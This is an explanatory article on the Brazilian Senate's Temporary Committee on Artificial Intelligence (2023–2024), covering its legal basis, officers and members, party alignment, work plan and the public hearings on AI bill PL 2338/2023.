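# The Brazilian Senate's Temporary Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA): creation, mandate and membership

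## Why the Senate created the committee and what it was asked to do

The Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (*Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, CTIA) was a committee of the Brazilian Federal Senate that studied the country's pending AI bills from August 2023 to December 2024. It had 13 full members and 13 alternates. It worked mainly on PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, an ordinary bill), a proposal to regulate AI that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had introduced in May 2023. The committee approved a rewritten version on 5 December 2024, and the Senate closed the committee twelve days later.

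Brazil's Congress has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies with 513 members and the Senate with 81, and a bill has to pass both. One chamber votes on the bill first and the other reviews it. If the reviewing chamber amends the bill, the bill goes back to the first chamber.

In the Senate, a bill normally goes through one or more standing committees, which are permanent and have fixed subject areas. In each committee, one senator, the rapporteur (*relator*), studies the bill, decides which amendments to recommend and writes the text for the vote. Under article 91 of the Senado Federal's *Regimento Interno*, the Senate's internal rules, a committee can settle most ordinary bills introduced by senators without a vote of the full Senate, which Brazilians call a "terminative" decision. The Senate can also form a temporary committee, which has one task and then dissolves.

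### The bills that piled up

Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced two AI bills in 2019. PL 5051/2019 would set principles for the use of AI, and PL 5691/2019 would create a National AI Policy. The second moved slowly through the ordinary committee process, and almost four years after its first reading no committee had voted on it. According to its procedural history, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019), the Senate sent it in October 2019 to the science and technology committee (CCT), with the constitution and justice committee (CCJ) to follow and take the terminative decision. The CCT approved a public hearing in February 2020 but decided in March 2022 not to hold it. Its rapporteur, Senator Rogério Carvalho, recommended approval that April, then took the bill back in June to re-examine it. A year later the Senate moved the bill to a new Committee on Communication and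 Digital Law (CCDD), where the search for a rapporteur began again.

PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had got further because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it. It reached the Senate in September 2021 and then stalled. In November, the congressional caucus for entrepreneurship wrote to ask for its approval, while Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked for the CCT to examine it. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) records that the Senate's presidency joined it in February 2022 to PL 5051/2019 and to PL 872/2021, a bill by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo on the use of AI. This meant that one debate would settle all three bills, but the presidency did not send them to any committee.

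### The Commission of Jurists

Pacheco assigned outside experts to reconcile the three bills. *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) dates the creation of this Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA) to February 2022. It was asked to draft a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a complete rewrite that replaces an existing bill. It had 18 members and no alternates, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 11ª Reunião* (2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

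The jurists first met on 30 March 2022 and held public hearings on four days in April and May. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of their last meeting, covers topics including the grading of risks, unacceptable risks, discrimination, the right to human intervention, and governance. Much of the later bill follows the same outline. The jurists also held an international seminar, at which Cueva asked Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later became the CTIA's rapporteur, to thank Pacheco for extending their deadline.

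According to the minutes, the jurists approved their final report on 1 December 2022 (Senado Federal, 2022). They handed it over on 6 December, which Pacheco later gave as the date of approval. Cueva told the members, according to a Senado Federal transcript, that the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions they had gathered.

In February 2023, the association of Brazilian software companies (ABES) and a co-signatory asked the Senate not to vote on the report until after a broad public consultation.

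On 3 May 2023 Pacheco filed the jurists' draft as a new bill, PL 2338/2023, although they had written it as a substitute for existing bills. Because the new bill started in the Senate, senators would have the last word on any changes the deputies made. If the Senate had instead rewritten PL 21/2020, a Chamber bill, the deputies would have had the last word. It is unclear whether Pacheco had this in mind. Pedro Ramos, a technology lawyer and professor writing in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* just after the CTIA's creation, mentioned rivalry between legislators and hostility to big technology companies as possible readings. He also complained that the jurists had never explained why they started from scratch, though it was Pacheco who turned their draft into a separate bill.

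By mid-August 2023 five bills were waiting, in different places:

| Bill | Author | Purpose | Position on 15 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 5051/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | Principles for the use of AI | Joined to PL 21/2020, with no committee |
| PL 5691/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | A National AI Policy | Before the CCDD, with the CCJ to follow |
| PL 21/2020 | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck | Foundations, principles and guidelines for AI | Through the Chamber, with no Senate committee |
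| PL 872/2021 | Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | Rules on the use of AI | Joined to PL 21/2020, with no committee |
| PL 2338/2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco | Rights, risk categories, liability and a supervising authority | No committee since 3 May |

### Request 722/2023, clause by clause

Pacheco asked for the committee in Senado Federal's *Requerimento nº 722, de 2023* (2023), an RQS, which is a request that the full Senate decides. He relied on articles 71 and 74, item I, of the Senate's internal rules. Article 71 provides for permanent and temporary committees. Article 74 divides the temporary ones into internal committees, external committees that represent the Senate at events, and committees of inquiry. Item I defines internal committees as those that the rules provide for a specific purpose.

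This legal basis is thinner than it looks. Gabriel Dezen Júnior, a legislative consultant on the Senate's staff, examined it in Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa Nº 2.746, de 2021* (2021), which was written about a different committee. He found that item I, read literally, covers only three cases: a committee on a draft legal code, one that handles impeachment charges, and one that reforms the internal rules themselves. A committee on AI bills fits none of these. But the Senate had long read the item more broadly and accepted temporary committees on any defined subject, such as the one on Covid-19. Dezen's note is a staff opinion, not a ruling, but it describes the practice Pacheco used, and the CTIA rested on that practice more than on the wording of article 74.

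Pacheco then set the committee's size at 13 full members and 13 alternates. The full members made up about one-sixth of the Senate, and there were fewer of them than on a typical standing committee. In the Senado Federal's 2006 consolidation of the rules, the subject committees had between 17 and 27 seats. Under article 78, party leaders nominate committee members in writing and the Senate's president appoints them, keeping as far as possible to the share of the Senate held by each party or bloc (a formal group of parties).

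The committee had "up to 120 days" to finish, which meant mid-December 2023 unless it obtained an extension. This was ambitious, because the Senate had failed to finish any work on AI since 2019.

Pacheco asked the committee to examine the bills "concerning" the jurists' final report, along with any new bills on the same matter. He listed the five bills in the table, including PL 5691/2019, which the jurists' own assignment had left out. Senators Carlos Portinho, in June 2022, and Jorge Kajuru, in July 2023, had already tried to bring that bill into the joint debate. Portinho's request lapsed at the end of the legislature.

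The last operative point was a suggestion that the Senate send later AI bills to the same committee. PL 3592/2023, on the use of AI to recreate the images and voices of dead people, was not on Pacheco's list but went to the CTIA with the others. Four more bills followed in February 2024, although two had left the package by July.

Pacheco gave few reasons for creating the committee. He praised the jurists' work and wrote that the Senate now had to continue it by examining the AI bills and consolidating them as far as possible. He did not explain why this called for a temporary committee when the CCT, the CCDD and the CCJ already existed. One possible reason, inferred from the referrals, is that a single committee would avoid the ordinary route, which could have taken the bills through several committees in sequence, each with its own rapporteur. The CCT's remit covers regulation and ethical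 questions in technology, the CCDD had just taken over digital matters, and the CCJ was next in line for PL 5691/2019. Pacheco did not make this argument in his request.

Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), the official log, dates the filing of the request, its approval by the full Senate and the naming of the members all to 15 August 2023. The committee first met the next afternoon. Pacheco was by then the author of both the main bill and the request for the committee, and held the office that refers bills and appoints committee members. The party leaders' nominations and the full Senate's vote were the checks on his power.

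### What the committee could and could not do

The committee's mandate was to examine bills, and the order naming its members added the word "deliberation". In practice, the rapporteur would write a report, normally with a substitute text attached. If the committee approved the report, it became the committee's formal opinion (*parecer*) and went to the full Senate.

The CTIA had most of the powers of a standing committee. According to Dezen's note, a temporary committee's powers are close to those in article 90 of the rules: it may hold public hearings, summon ministers, ask officials or citizens to testify, request documents and study the matter that led to its creation.

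The CTIA could not investigate like a parliamentary committee of inquiry, which can have a reluctant witness brought in by force and can lift the secrecy of bank, tax and telephone records. Dezen states explicitly that temporary committees have neither power. The CTIA could hear a technology company's representative, but it could not compel the company to disclose its files.

The committee also could not regulate AI, because article 90 does not let committees issue binding rules for companies or public bodies. Under PL 2338/2023 as Pacheco filed it, the executive branch would choose an authority to handle supervision, which would begin only after the bill became law.

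The CTIA could not pass the law itself. When the Senate referred PL 5691/2019 in 2019, it expressly gave the CCJ the power to make a terminative decision. The order that sent the bills to the CTIA grants no such power and provides only for examination. After the committee approved its text, the full Senate still had to vote on it, and the bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies for review.

### A replacement for the standing committees

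Whether a temporary committee considers a bill in place of the standing committees or only prepares a text for them depends on how the bill is referred. Under article 48 of the internal rules, the president of the Senate distributes bills to committees and joins those on related subjects. Nothing in articles 71 to 76 takes a bill away from a standing committee when a temporary one is created.

On 16 August 2023, the day after the CTIA's creation, the presidency used both powers, joining the five bills with PL 3592/2023 and sending all six to the temporary committee. This ended Carvalho's work as rapporteur for PL 5691/2019 in the CCDD, and the bill never went back there or on to the CCJ. The same order disposed of Cunha's request, by then nearly two years old, for the CCT to examine PL 21/2020. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the procedural history of PL 2338/2023,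 lists the CTIA as the only committee between the bill's filing and the full Senate's vote. The CTIA therefore replaced the standing committees for these bills. This made its membership and timetable more important, because no other Senate committee would be able to correct the text.

### Early objections

In his article, the fullest early criticism, Ramos objected to using the jurists' draft as the sole point of reference, not to a temporary committee as such. He conceded that PL 2338/2023 was the most complete of the bills he compared, and called the jurists' work technical and well made. He considered the older Senate bills too general to build on and found PL 21/2020 thin on bias, copyright and governance.

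He complained that the jurists had overcorrected. He argued that a law full of specific duties and heavy fines could strengthen the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. He also thought the draft followed the European Union's AI Act too closely, gave too much power to one central regulator, and set fixed lists of high-risk uses that would soon go out of date.

Ramos advises technology clients, which is relevant to his warnings about the burden of regulation, but his procedural objection does not depend on it. He argued that the industries that use AI, as opposed to those that build it, had barely taken part in the jurists' debates. The software industry had at least some access, since Loren Spíndola, who later spoke to the CTIA for ABES, sat on the jurists' first panel, but that does not answer his objection for farming, energy or medical equipment. Above all, Ramos warned the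 Senate against hurrying. He wanted it to hear from those sectors and from other countries of the Global South, open the text to public comment article by article, and hold hearings outside Brasília.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that without active duties of transparency and diversity, starting at the design stage, AI would entrench structural discrimination. It also argued that regulation serves innovation because it opens the way to responsible use. This view conflicts with Ramos's worry about detailed obligations. The disagreement is partly about how much such duties would cost Brazilian firms and how much discrimination they would prevent, and nobody had evidence on either question in 2023.

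Pacheco's request did not require the senators to side with the jurists in that disagreement. He had put five bills before them on equal terms, and they could build on any of these or write something else. But he had also used the jurists' report to define their subject, and the committee soon treated the jurists' draft as the leading option. In his proposed work plan for the committee, Senado Federal's *Proposta Plano de Trabalho*, Gomes described that draft, PL 2338/2023, as the most mature proposal on the subject so far.

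## Its officers, members and party balance in August 2023

The CTIA first met on 16 August 2023, for 18 minutes. Marcos Pontes of the Liberal Party (PL) opened the meeting and, citing an agreement, proposed electing Carlos Viana of Podemos as chair and himself as vice-chair by acclamation. The senators agreed. Viana then announced, citing the same agreement, that Eduardo Gomes, also of the PL, would be rapporteur. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, the three then gave speeches. Viana also tried to present a request for a joint hearing with a senior vice-president of Google, but the meeting could not take votes, so he invited everyone present instead.

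The Senate's records give different dates for the election. The membership list, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, gives 17 August. The transcript and the official result sheet, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023), give 16 August. Staff completed the result sheet on 17 August, which may explain the later date.

### What each office controls

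A committee chair sets the agenda, calls the meetings, names the rapporteur and breaks ties, according to an explainer in O Mundo Diplomático. The chair can therefore delay a finished report by not putting it to a vote, as Viana did in July 2024. The vice-chair stands in when the chair is away.

Other members can propose amendments to the rapporteur's report or reject it entirely, but the rapporteur writes the text they respond to. Under the Senate's internal rules, a chair who acts as rapporteur must hand over the chair while the committee debates or votes on that matter. In the CTIA, different people held the two posts from the start, so Gomes needed Viana's cooperation to get his text to a vote.

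### Viana, Gomes and Pontes

All three had worked for or with Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president who lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party (PT).

Viana, from Minas Gerais, had been one of the Bolsonaro government's vice-leaders in the Senate since 2020. The government leader speaks for the president in the chamber and advises allied senators how to vote. In April 2022 Viana joined the PL, Bolsonaro's party, and Bolsonaro chose him as leader, according to *Bolsonaro escolhe como Carlos Viana novo líder do governo no Senado*, a report by Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. But the government never published the appointment, so he never formally became leader. His press office said he had accepted and then heard nothing more, according to the same site's *Bancada do PSD articula barrar nome de Alexandre Silveira para liderança*. In August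 2022 Bolsonaro confirmed him as his candidate for governor of Minas Gerais, Congresso em Foco reported. By August 2023 Viana was in Podemos.

In his opening speech, Viana dwelt on AI's harms, warning that developers may not know exactly how their algorithms work and mentioning racial discrimination in social programmes. He wanted a law that supported developers but set limits based on respect for life, people and private data, and he said nobody wanted to restrict the development of AI techniques. He described the committee's task as improving the jurists' text.

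Gomes, from Tocantins, held the most senior political post of the three. In October 2019, when Gomes belonged to the centrist MDB, Bolsonaro made him government leader in Congress, a role that covers joint sessions of the two chambers. He replaced the deputy Joice Hasselmann, who had refused to back Bolsonaro's son Eduardo for a party post, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senador do MDB substitui Joice como líder do governo no Congresso*. The local news site Cleber Toledo reported that Irajá, another senator from Tocantins, later said Gomes had held the job for three years and three months, which would take him to the end of Bolsonaro's term.

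Gomes told the committee that people had once been certain AI could not be regulated, and were now certain that it needed some regulation. He wanted rules that addressed its adverse effects without holding back its benefits. He also promised as many hearings as Viana scheduled and said that, after the jurists' work, it was time for the various sectors to take part. This partly addressed Ramos's complaint about the jurists' debates.

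Pontes, a former astronaut, had been Bolsonaro's minister of science and technology. He told the committee that as minister he had taken part in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international forum. He wanted AI to advise people while humans kept responsibility for decisions. He proposed examining the technology's development, its uses in each sector and their effects, all within a legal framework. He said the law should prevent ethical problems and invasions of privacy without restricting Brazilian companies or making them less competitive. He argued that technology transforms and creates jobs instead of eliminating them.

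All three accepted that Brazil should have an AI law, even though two of them had recently served a right-wing government. In their speeches, none of them took a position on who should supervise AI or which uses should count as high-risk.

### The original members

Senado Federal's *Pauta da 1ª Reunião* (2023), the agenda for the first meeting, lists these 13 full members. Their blocs replaced several of them between June and December 2024.

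| Full member | Party | State | Role or earlier AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniella Ribeiro | PSD | Paraíba | |
| Vanderlan Cardoso | PSD | Goiás | |
| Nelsinho Trad | PSD | Mato Grosso do Sul | |
| Carlos Viana | Podemos | Minas Gerais | Chair |
| Styvenson Valentim | Podemos | Rio Grande do Norte | PL 5051/2019 and PL 5691/2019 |
| Eduardo Gomes | PL | Tocantins | Rapporteur |
| Marcos Pontes | PL | São Paulo | Vice-chair |
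| Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | MDB | Paraíba | PL 872/2021 |
| Efraim Filho | União Brasil | Paraíba | |
| Weverton | PDT | Maranhão | |
| Fabiano Contarato | PT | Espírito Santo | |
| Chico Rodrigues | PSB | Roraima | |
| Laércio Oliveira | PP | Sergipe | |

Valentim and Veneziano wrote three of the five bills, so they had a personal stake in how the committee treated the older proposals, but neither was one of its officers.

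The 13 alternates were Rodrigo Cunha (Podemos), Izalci Lucas (PSDB), Marcelo Castro (MDB), Alan Rick (União), Cid Gomes (PDT), Angelo Coronel, Mara Gabrilli and Sérgio Petecão (all PSD), Rogério Carvalho (PT), Flávio Arns (PSB), Carlos Portinho and Marcos Rogério (both PL), and Mecias de Jesus (Republicanos). Castro left after two days, and Pacheco replaced him with Alessandro Vieira, according to Senado Federal. Carvalho, Cunha and Portinho had already dealt with the pending bills.

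The CTIA also included every member of the seven-member board that runs the Senate except Pacheco. Veneziano, Weverton, Rodrigues and Valentim were full members of the committee, and Cunha and Carvalho were alternates. Congresso em Foco's *Alcolumbre terá PL e PT na vice-presidência do Senado* lists the board's members. Party leaders nominated the committee's members, so this overlap does not prove that Pacheco picked them.

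### Government, centre and opposition

By one measure, the government had a majority on the committee, since parties with ministers in Lula's cabinet on 16 August 2023 held eight of the 13 seats. These parties were the PT, PSB, PDT, MDB, PSD and União. União held the tourism and communications ministries, while the PP still had none, according to Congresso em Foco. Podemos and the PL were also outside the cabinet, and together with the PP they held the other five seats. When the PP received the sports ministry in September, the count became nine to four, although no senator had changed seats.

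Senate floor votes suggest a less comfortable balance for the government. Radar do Congresso, Congresso em Foco's vote tracker, calculates how often each senator follows the government leader's instructions. According to the site's *No Senado, cinco partidos votam com o governo*, the PT, MDB, PDT, PSD and PSB did so more than 80% of the time in 2023 and 2024. Those parties had seven CTIA seats. The site placed União in the middle and Podemos, the PP and the PL on the side leaning towards the opposition.

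The senators' individual records change this balance again. Trad's party, the PSD, had ministers in the government, and in December 2022 he had voted for the constitutional amendment that let Lula's incoming government spend more, as O Jacaré's *Nelsinho, Simone e Soraya aprovam PEC da Transição e dão 1ª vitória* (2022) reported. But two months later, while leading the PSD in the Senate, he backed the PL's Rogério Marinho for Senate president against Pacheco, a fellow PSD member, according to Correio Braziliense (2023). He fits best in the centre, with Efraim Filho of União. Valentim belongs there too, if only because Podemos called itself independent and he had no known role in either camp. Viana was also in Podemos, but his work for Bolsonaro places him nearer the opposition.

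| Position | By ministers in the cabinet | By known alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 8: all members from the PT, PSB, PDT, MDB, PSD and União | 6: Contarato, Rodrigues, Weverton, Veneziano, Ribeiro, Cardoso |
| Centre | No separate group | 3: Trad, Efraim Filho, Valentim |
| Opposition or outside the cabinet | 5: all members from Podemos, the PL and the PP | 4: Gomes, Pontes, Viana, Oliveira |

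The alignment column is a judgement, and the evidence for some placements is weak. Ribeiro, Cardoso and Oliveira are classified mainly by their parties' records. Weverton counts as a government senator, but Brasil de Fato reported that in September 2023 he voted in committee with the opposition for a bill restricting Indigenous land claims. Even on this fairly generous count, the government had six likely votes, one short of a majority of the full committee.

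### Why party labels are a poor guide

A party's ministries can be a misleading guide to how its senators vote, as the PP shows. Its senators sided with the government 80% of the time up to June 2023, but 59% by the end of October, after the party joined the cabinet. Over the same months, the PP's deputies moved closer to Lula. Congresso em Foco's *Governismo do PP e Republicanos cresce na Câmara e despenca no Senado* links the contrast to the small size of the party's Senate group and the influence of Bolsonaro's former ministers in it. One of them, Tereza Cristina, led the Senate group.

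Ricardo de João Braga, a political scientist quoted in Congresso em Foco's *Partido com ministério supera o PL como o mais oposicionista no Senado*, adds that senators find it harder than deputies to hide a vote from their electorate, and that each vote carries more weight in a chamber of 81. Both make it harder for a party to trade its senators' support for a ministry.

A minister could also vote against the government. Carlos Fávaro, Lula's agriculture minister, took leave from his post to help the government with votes in the Senate. He then voted to overturn Lula's veto on Indigenous land claims, according to Congresso em Foco's *Ministro de Lula ajuda a derrubar veto do presidente ao marco temporal*. The Senate overturned the veto by 53 votes to 19.

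The voting percentages include minor and uncontroversial votes, so a senator or party can score high and still oppose the government on the most important bills. Correio Braziliense (2023) reported that PP senators opposed the government's new fiscal rules, one of its main economic bills, in June 2023, when the party's score was still about 80%. Absences also lower a senator's score, even when they have nothing to do with politics. Party averages hide wide differences between senators. Marcos do Val of Podemos had the lowest score of any senator in 2023, at 37%, according to Congresso em Foco, while his party's average that autumn was 63%.

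Lula's government had written none of the five bills on the committee's list, so a senator's loyalty to Lula was weak evidence of how that senator would vote on AI rules.

### How the PL got two of the three offices

In August 2023 the PL had two of the CTIA's 13 seats and two of its three main offices, an unusual position given its recent defeat in the Senate. Its candidate, Marinho, had lost the Senate presidency to Pacheco in February, and the party then failed to win a place on the Senate's board despite having 13 senators, according to Congresso em Foco's *PL fica fora da Mesa Diretora do Senado. Veja nova composição* (2023). The opposition chaired no committee in 2023 or 2024 because it had not joined Pacheco's winning alliance, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado instala comissões na quarta-feira* (2025).

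The rules allowed this because proportionality applies to seats, not offices. The members elected Pontes as vice-chair, and the chair could name any member as rapporteur.

The only known account of the agreement is in the transcript of the first meeting, where Pontes and Viana each mentioned it without giving its terms. Gomes said he was relieved to see Viana in the chair and thanked him for his *articulação*, or political groundwork, with Pacheco. These remarks suggest that Viana helped to arrange the agreement and that Pacheco was involved, but they do not show who proposed Gomes or what anyone received in return.

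Several things may explain the choice. Pontes had run the ministry responsible for science and technology. Gomes had followed the jurists' work and had been on reasonable terms with Pacheco for some time. According to Congresso em Foco, Gomes had planned to run for vice-president of the Senate on Pacheco's slate before the MDB chose Veneziano instead. Pacheco may also have seen an advantage in having an opposition senator write the text, since the PL would find it harder to dismiss the result as a government bill, though no one involved has confirmed that motive.

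The arrangement gave the PL control over the drafting but not the outcome, because Gomes would need at least five votes from outside his party if all 13 members voted.

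## The work plan and the public hearings

Eduardo Gomes read out his work plan at the committee's second meeting, on 12 September 2023. He proposed that the committee start from the jurists' material, then take written contributions, meet experts and interested groups, and hold public hearings. The hearings and written contributions would take about 90 days. He would then write his report in 15 days, and the committee would discuss and vote on it.

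This timetable did not fit the committee's mid-December deadline. Four weeks of the committee's 120 days had already passed, and another 105 days would have run to late December. On 20 September, Viana said that he and Gomes wanted to finish the hearings by the end of November, according to Senado Federal's transcript of the third meeting (2023).

At the second meeting, Viana also said the committee's job now was to listen to the people who build and apply AI (Senado Federal, 2023). He called the jurists' legal contribution very important but said it could not override growth and the development of new areas. Gomes again spoke of hearing every sector.

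### The seven themes and the changes to them

The plan had seven themes, the first of which was only the opening session. The committee approved the plan with all the changes that Pontes and Gomes proposed at the meeting.

| Theme in Gomes's proposal | Change on 12 September |
|---|---|
| 1. Opening: aims and themes | None |
| 2. General aspects: definitions and history of AI | Pontes added the development of technologies for AI |
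| 3. Regulation abroad, enforcement and coordination | None |
| 4. Existing law and its gaps: banned practices, liability, privacy, transparency, automated decisions, bias, risk | None |
| 5. Impacts of AI and innovation: the economy, precaution, jobs | Pontes replaced "impacts" with "applications", added strategic sectors and questioned the item on precaution |
| 6. Intellectual property and copyright | None |
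| 7. Impacts on public services | Pontes added cybersecurity and sovereignty |
| | Gomes added an eighth theme, the regulatory system |

Pontes objected to an item that paired innovation with the precautionary principle, the idea that a risk of serious harm justifies caution before anyone has proved the harm. He thought protecting people's privacy and other interests was enough. He argued that extra caution at the innovation stage might restrict something in Brazil that another country allowed, and Brazil would end up importing it. When Viana asked whether he wanted to remove the principle, Pontes suggested calling the item "AI and innovation, something like that". Gomes accepted all his suggestions.

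Gomes added the question of who would enforce the law. He expected this to be the committee's first big dispute, because AI touches the work of every regulatory agency. He wanted to strengthen the data protection authority (ANPD), which he considered perhaps the best suited to the subject.

The Senado Federal log lists the amended plan under both 12 and 18 September. The fifth theme's final title was "Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Innovation", which Senator Izalci Lucas quoted in a request that October.

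### How a hearing came about

A senator proposed a hearing by filing a request (REQ), which the committee itself decided. On 20 September the committee approved three REQs from Pontes in a seven-minute meeting. It used symbolic votes, in which senators who agree stay as they are and nobody records individual positions.

Most of the first round of hearings came from Gomes's REQ 4/2023, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 4ª Reunião* (2023). He asked for hearings on seven subjects. For the first, the jurists' report, he wanted to hear Cueva, Mendes and other members of their commission. He named no guests for the other six. The committee approved the request on 4 October and held the first hearing on 17 October. Mendes spoke at it, but Cueva is not among the listed speakers.

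The committee therefore voted on the subjects of these hearings but not on most of the speakers. Viana had left two weeks between meetings so that the secretariat could work on the guest list. Izalci Lucas's REQ 5/2023 instead named nine guests for a hearing on applications and innovation. The log does not record its approval, and the committee held no hearing under it. Of the nine organisations on his list, all but the science ministry and an association of research institutes spoke at other hearings.

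The committee's meetings aired on television and online, and some guests joined by video. The Senate described the hearings as "interactive". At a science committee hearing in 2024, it told viewers they could send questions or comments through the e-Cidadania website or by telephone.

### The fourteen hearings

The committee held the first round of ten hearings on eight days over a 16-day period. Gomes had planned about 90 days for this stage.

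The second round of hearings took place after he had presented a text. On 18 June 2024, the day he read his report, the committee approved REQ 2/2024, which led to three hearings on consecutive days in July and one in September. The full Senate had held a separate debate on the bill on 11 June.

| Date | Subject | Request | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Oct 2023 | The jurists' final report | REQ 4/2023 | 5 |
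| 18 Oct 2023 | Universities and research institutions | REQ 1/2023 | 4 |
| 19 Oct 2023 | General legal and technical aspects of AI | REQ 4/2023 | 8 |
| 19 Oct 2023 | Health | REQ 2/2023 | 6 |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Regulatory approaches in Brazil and abroad | REQ 4/2023 | 6 |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Impacts on competitiveness, research, education and jobs | REQ 4/2023 | 8 |
| 26 Oct 2023 | Central aspects of regulation, such as risk, liability and rights | REQ 4/2023 | 10 |
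| 31 Oct 2023 | Elections and the spread of information | REQ 4/2023 | 9 |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Cybercrime and criminal justice | REQ 4/2023 | 5 |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Industry, farming, the public sector, finance and the courts | REQ 3/2023 | 8 |
| 1 Jul 2024 | Risk categories and risk assessment | REQ 2/2024 | 7 |
| 2 Jul 2024 | PL 2338/2023 in general | REQ 2/2024 | 9 |
| 3 Jul 2024 | Governance of AI systems | REQ 2/2024 | 11 |
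| 4 Sep 2024 | Self-regulation and good practice | REQ 2/2024 | 5 |

The hearings did not cover the whole plan. Copyright was one of the plan's seven themes, but it was not the stated subject of any hearing. Artists first spoke in July 2024, at the hearing on governance. Farming was one of the subjects on 1 November, but none of that day's eight speakers came from a farming organisation, so Ramos's objection about neglected industries still applied to farming.

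Organisations could also write to the committee. In a November 2023 note, the software industry association ABES (2023) argued that liability rules and penalties as strict as those in PL 2338/2023 would make Brazil's regulation among the most restrictive in the world and drive away research and development. It asked whether Brazil wanted to produce technology or only consume it, which in its view was what much of the European Union did. ABES also spoke at a hearing in each round.

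### Who spoke

The official log lists 101 appearances by 94 speakers, six of whom spoke more than once. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, spoke three times. The log is a better basis for a count than the agendas, which include people who did not speak. For example, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 19ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Flávio Lara Resende as a guest for 3 July, but the log does not include him.

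The table below counts each appearance once, under the affiliation listed in the log. Business includes trade associations. Government includes courts, prosecutors, official councils and the European Commission. Academia includes public laboratories and teaching hospitals, and civil society includes think tanks, unions and professional bodies.

| Sector | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 24 (35%) | 4 (13%) | 28 |
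| Civil society | 18 (26%) | 7 (22%) | 25 |
| Government | 14 (20%) | 2 (6%) | 16 |
| Business | 13 (19%) | 15 (47%) | 28 |
| Artists | 0 | 4 (13%) | 4 |
| Total | 69 | 32 | 101 |

Some speakers' categories are debatable. Ana Bialer, for instance, counts here as business, but she sat on an official data protection council as well as advising a business-backed group. The change between the rounds is too large to depend on such cases. Moving any five of the 2023 civil-society speakers to business would raise the business share that year only to 26%.

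In 2023 the committee mostly heard academics explain AI and the options for regulating it. By 2024 it had a text to discuss, and business representatives were the largest group of speakers. On 1 July, when the subject was risk categories, six of the seven speakers came from business and the seventh sat on the national cybersecurity committee. Academics and civil-society groups spoke the next day, at the general hearing. No regulator spoke in 2024, although the ANPD had sent a speaker to two of the 2023 hearings.

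### Criticism of the guest list

On 20 October 2023, during the first week of hearings, Coalizão Direitos na Rede complained that the committee had announced a hearing only in the week it took place and had not been open about who would speak or how it chose them. Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), an open letter signed by more than 30 organisations, repeated the complaint the following August. The signatories added that the committee, like the jurists before it, had problems with demographic and sectoral representation. They asked legislators to commit to hearing civil society and to give it seats in the bodies that would oversee AI.

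The complaint about selection is consistent with REQ 4/2023, which left most of the guest list open. Two of the letter's individual signatories, Paula Guedes and Tarcízio Silva, had themselves spoken at hearings.

The fullest study of the hearings is Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes's master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil* (2026), which analysed the transcripts and the backgrounds of 104 speakers, including legislators. By her count, 27% of the speakers were women, and only five people came from outside the technical, political and business elite: one Indigenous representative, one Black activist, one trade unionist and two musicians. She found nobody speaking for older people, people with disabilities or poor urban communities. She concluded that the resulting law would have a deficit of democratic legitimacy, but did not claim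 that the exclusion was deliberate.

Her figure of five is somewhat low. She counted the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat as artists, but not the heads of the associations for children's authors and for voice actors, who spoke at the same hearing. Her list also omits all five guests from September 2024. Neither omission changes the overall picture, since the September guests were a lawyer, two people from industry bodies and two from policy institutes.

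She sees the trend more favourably and describes the hearings as increasingly inclusive. She cites the average number of speaker categories per hearing, which rose from 2.0 in the first five hearings to 3.25 in 2024. This measures the variety of speakers but not how evenly the committee divided the places among them. Business could therefore take almost half the places in 2024 while diversity increased by her measure.

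The senators responded mostly by pointing to how much they had listened. At the hearing on 2 July 2024, Viana said the committee was open to all proposals. The rapporteur said that the debate, starting with the jurists, had already included hundreds of public hearings. The committee had held 12 by then, and the jurists had held theirs on four days, so he must have been counting many other events. In these remarks, neither senator explained how the committee chose its speakers.

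Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), writing for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, studied the Chamber's later hearings in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. They identified three themes that the Senate had not explored in depth: digital sovereignty for individual states, shared computing infrastructure and bioethics committees for digital technology. They checked whether an idea was new by looking for it in the Senate's final report, so a speaker may have raised one of these subjects at a CTIA hearing even if the report left it out.

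### Which senators took part

The log lists the guests at each hearing but not the senators. Among the officers, Pontes chaired at least five of the ten hearings in 2023 and Gomes at least three, according to Senado Federal's transcripts of the hearings (2023). Viana chaired on 2 and 3 July 2024.

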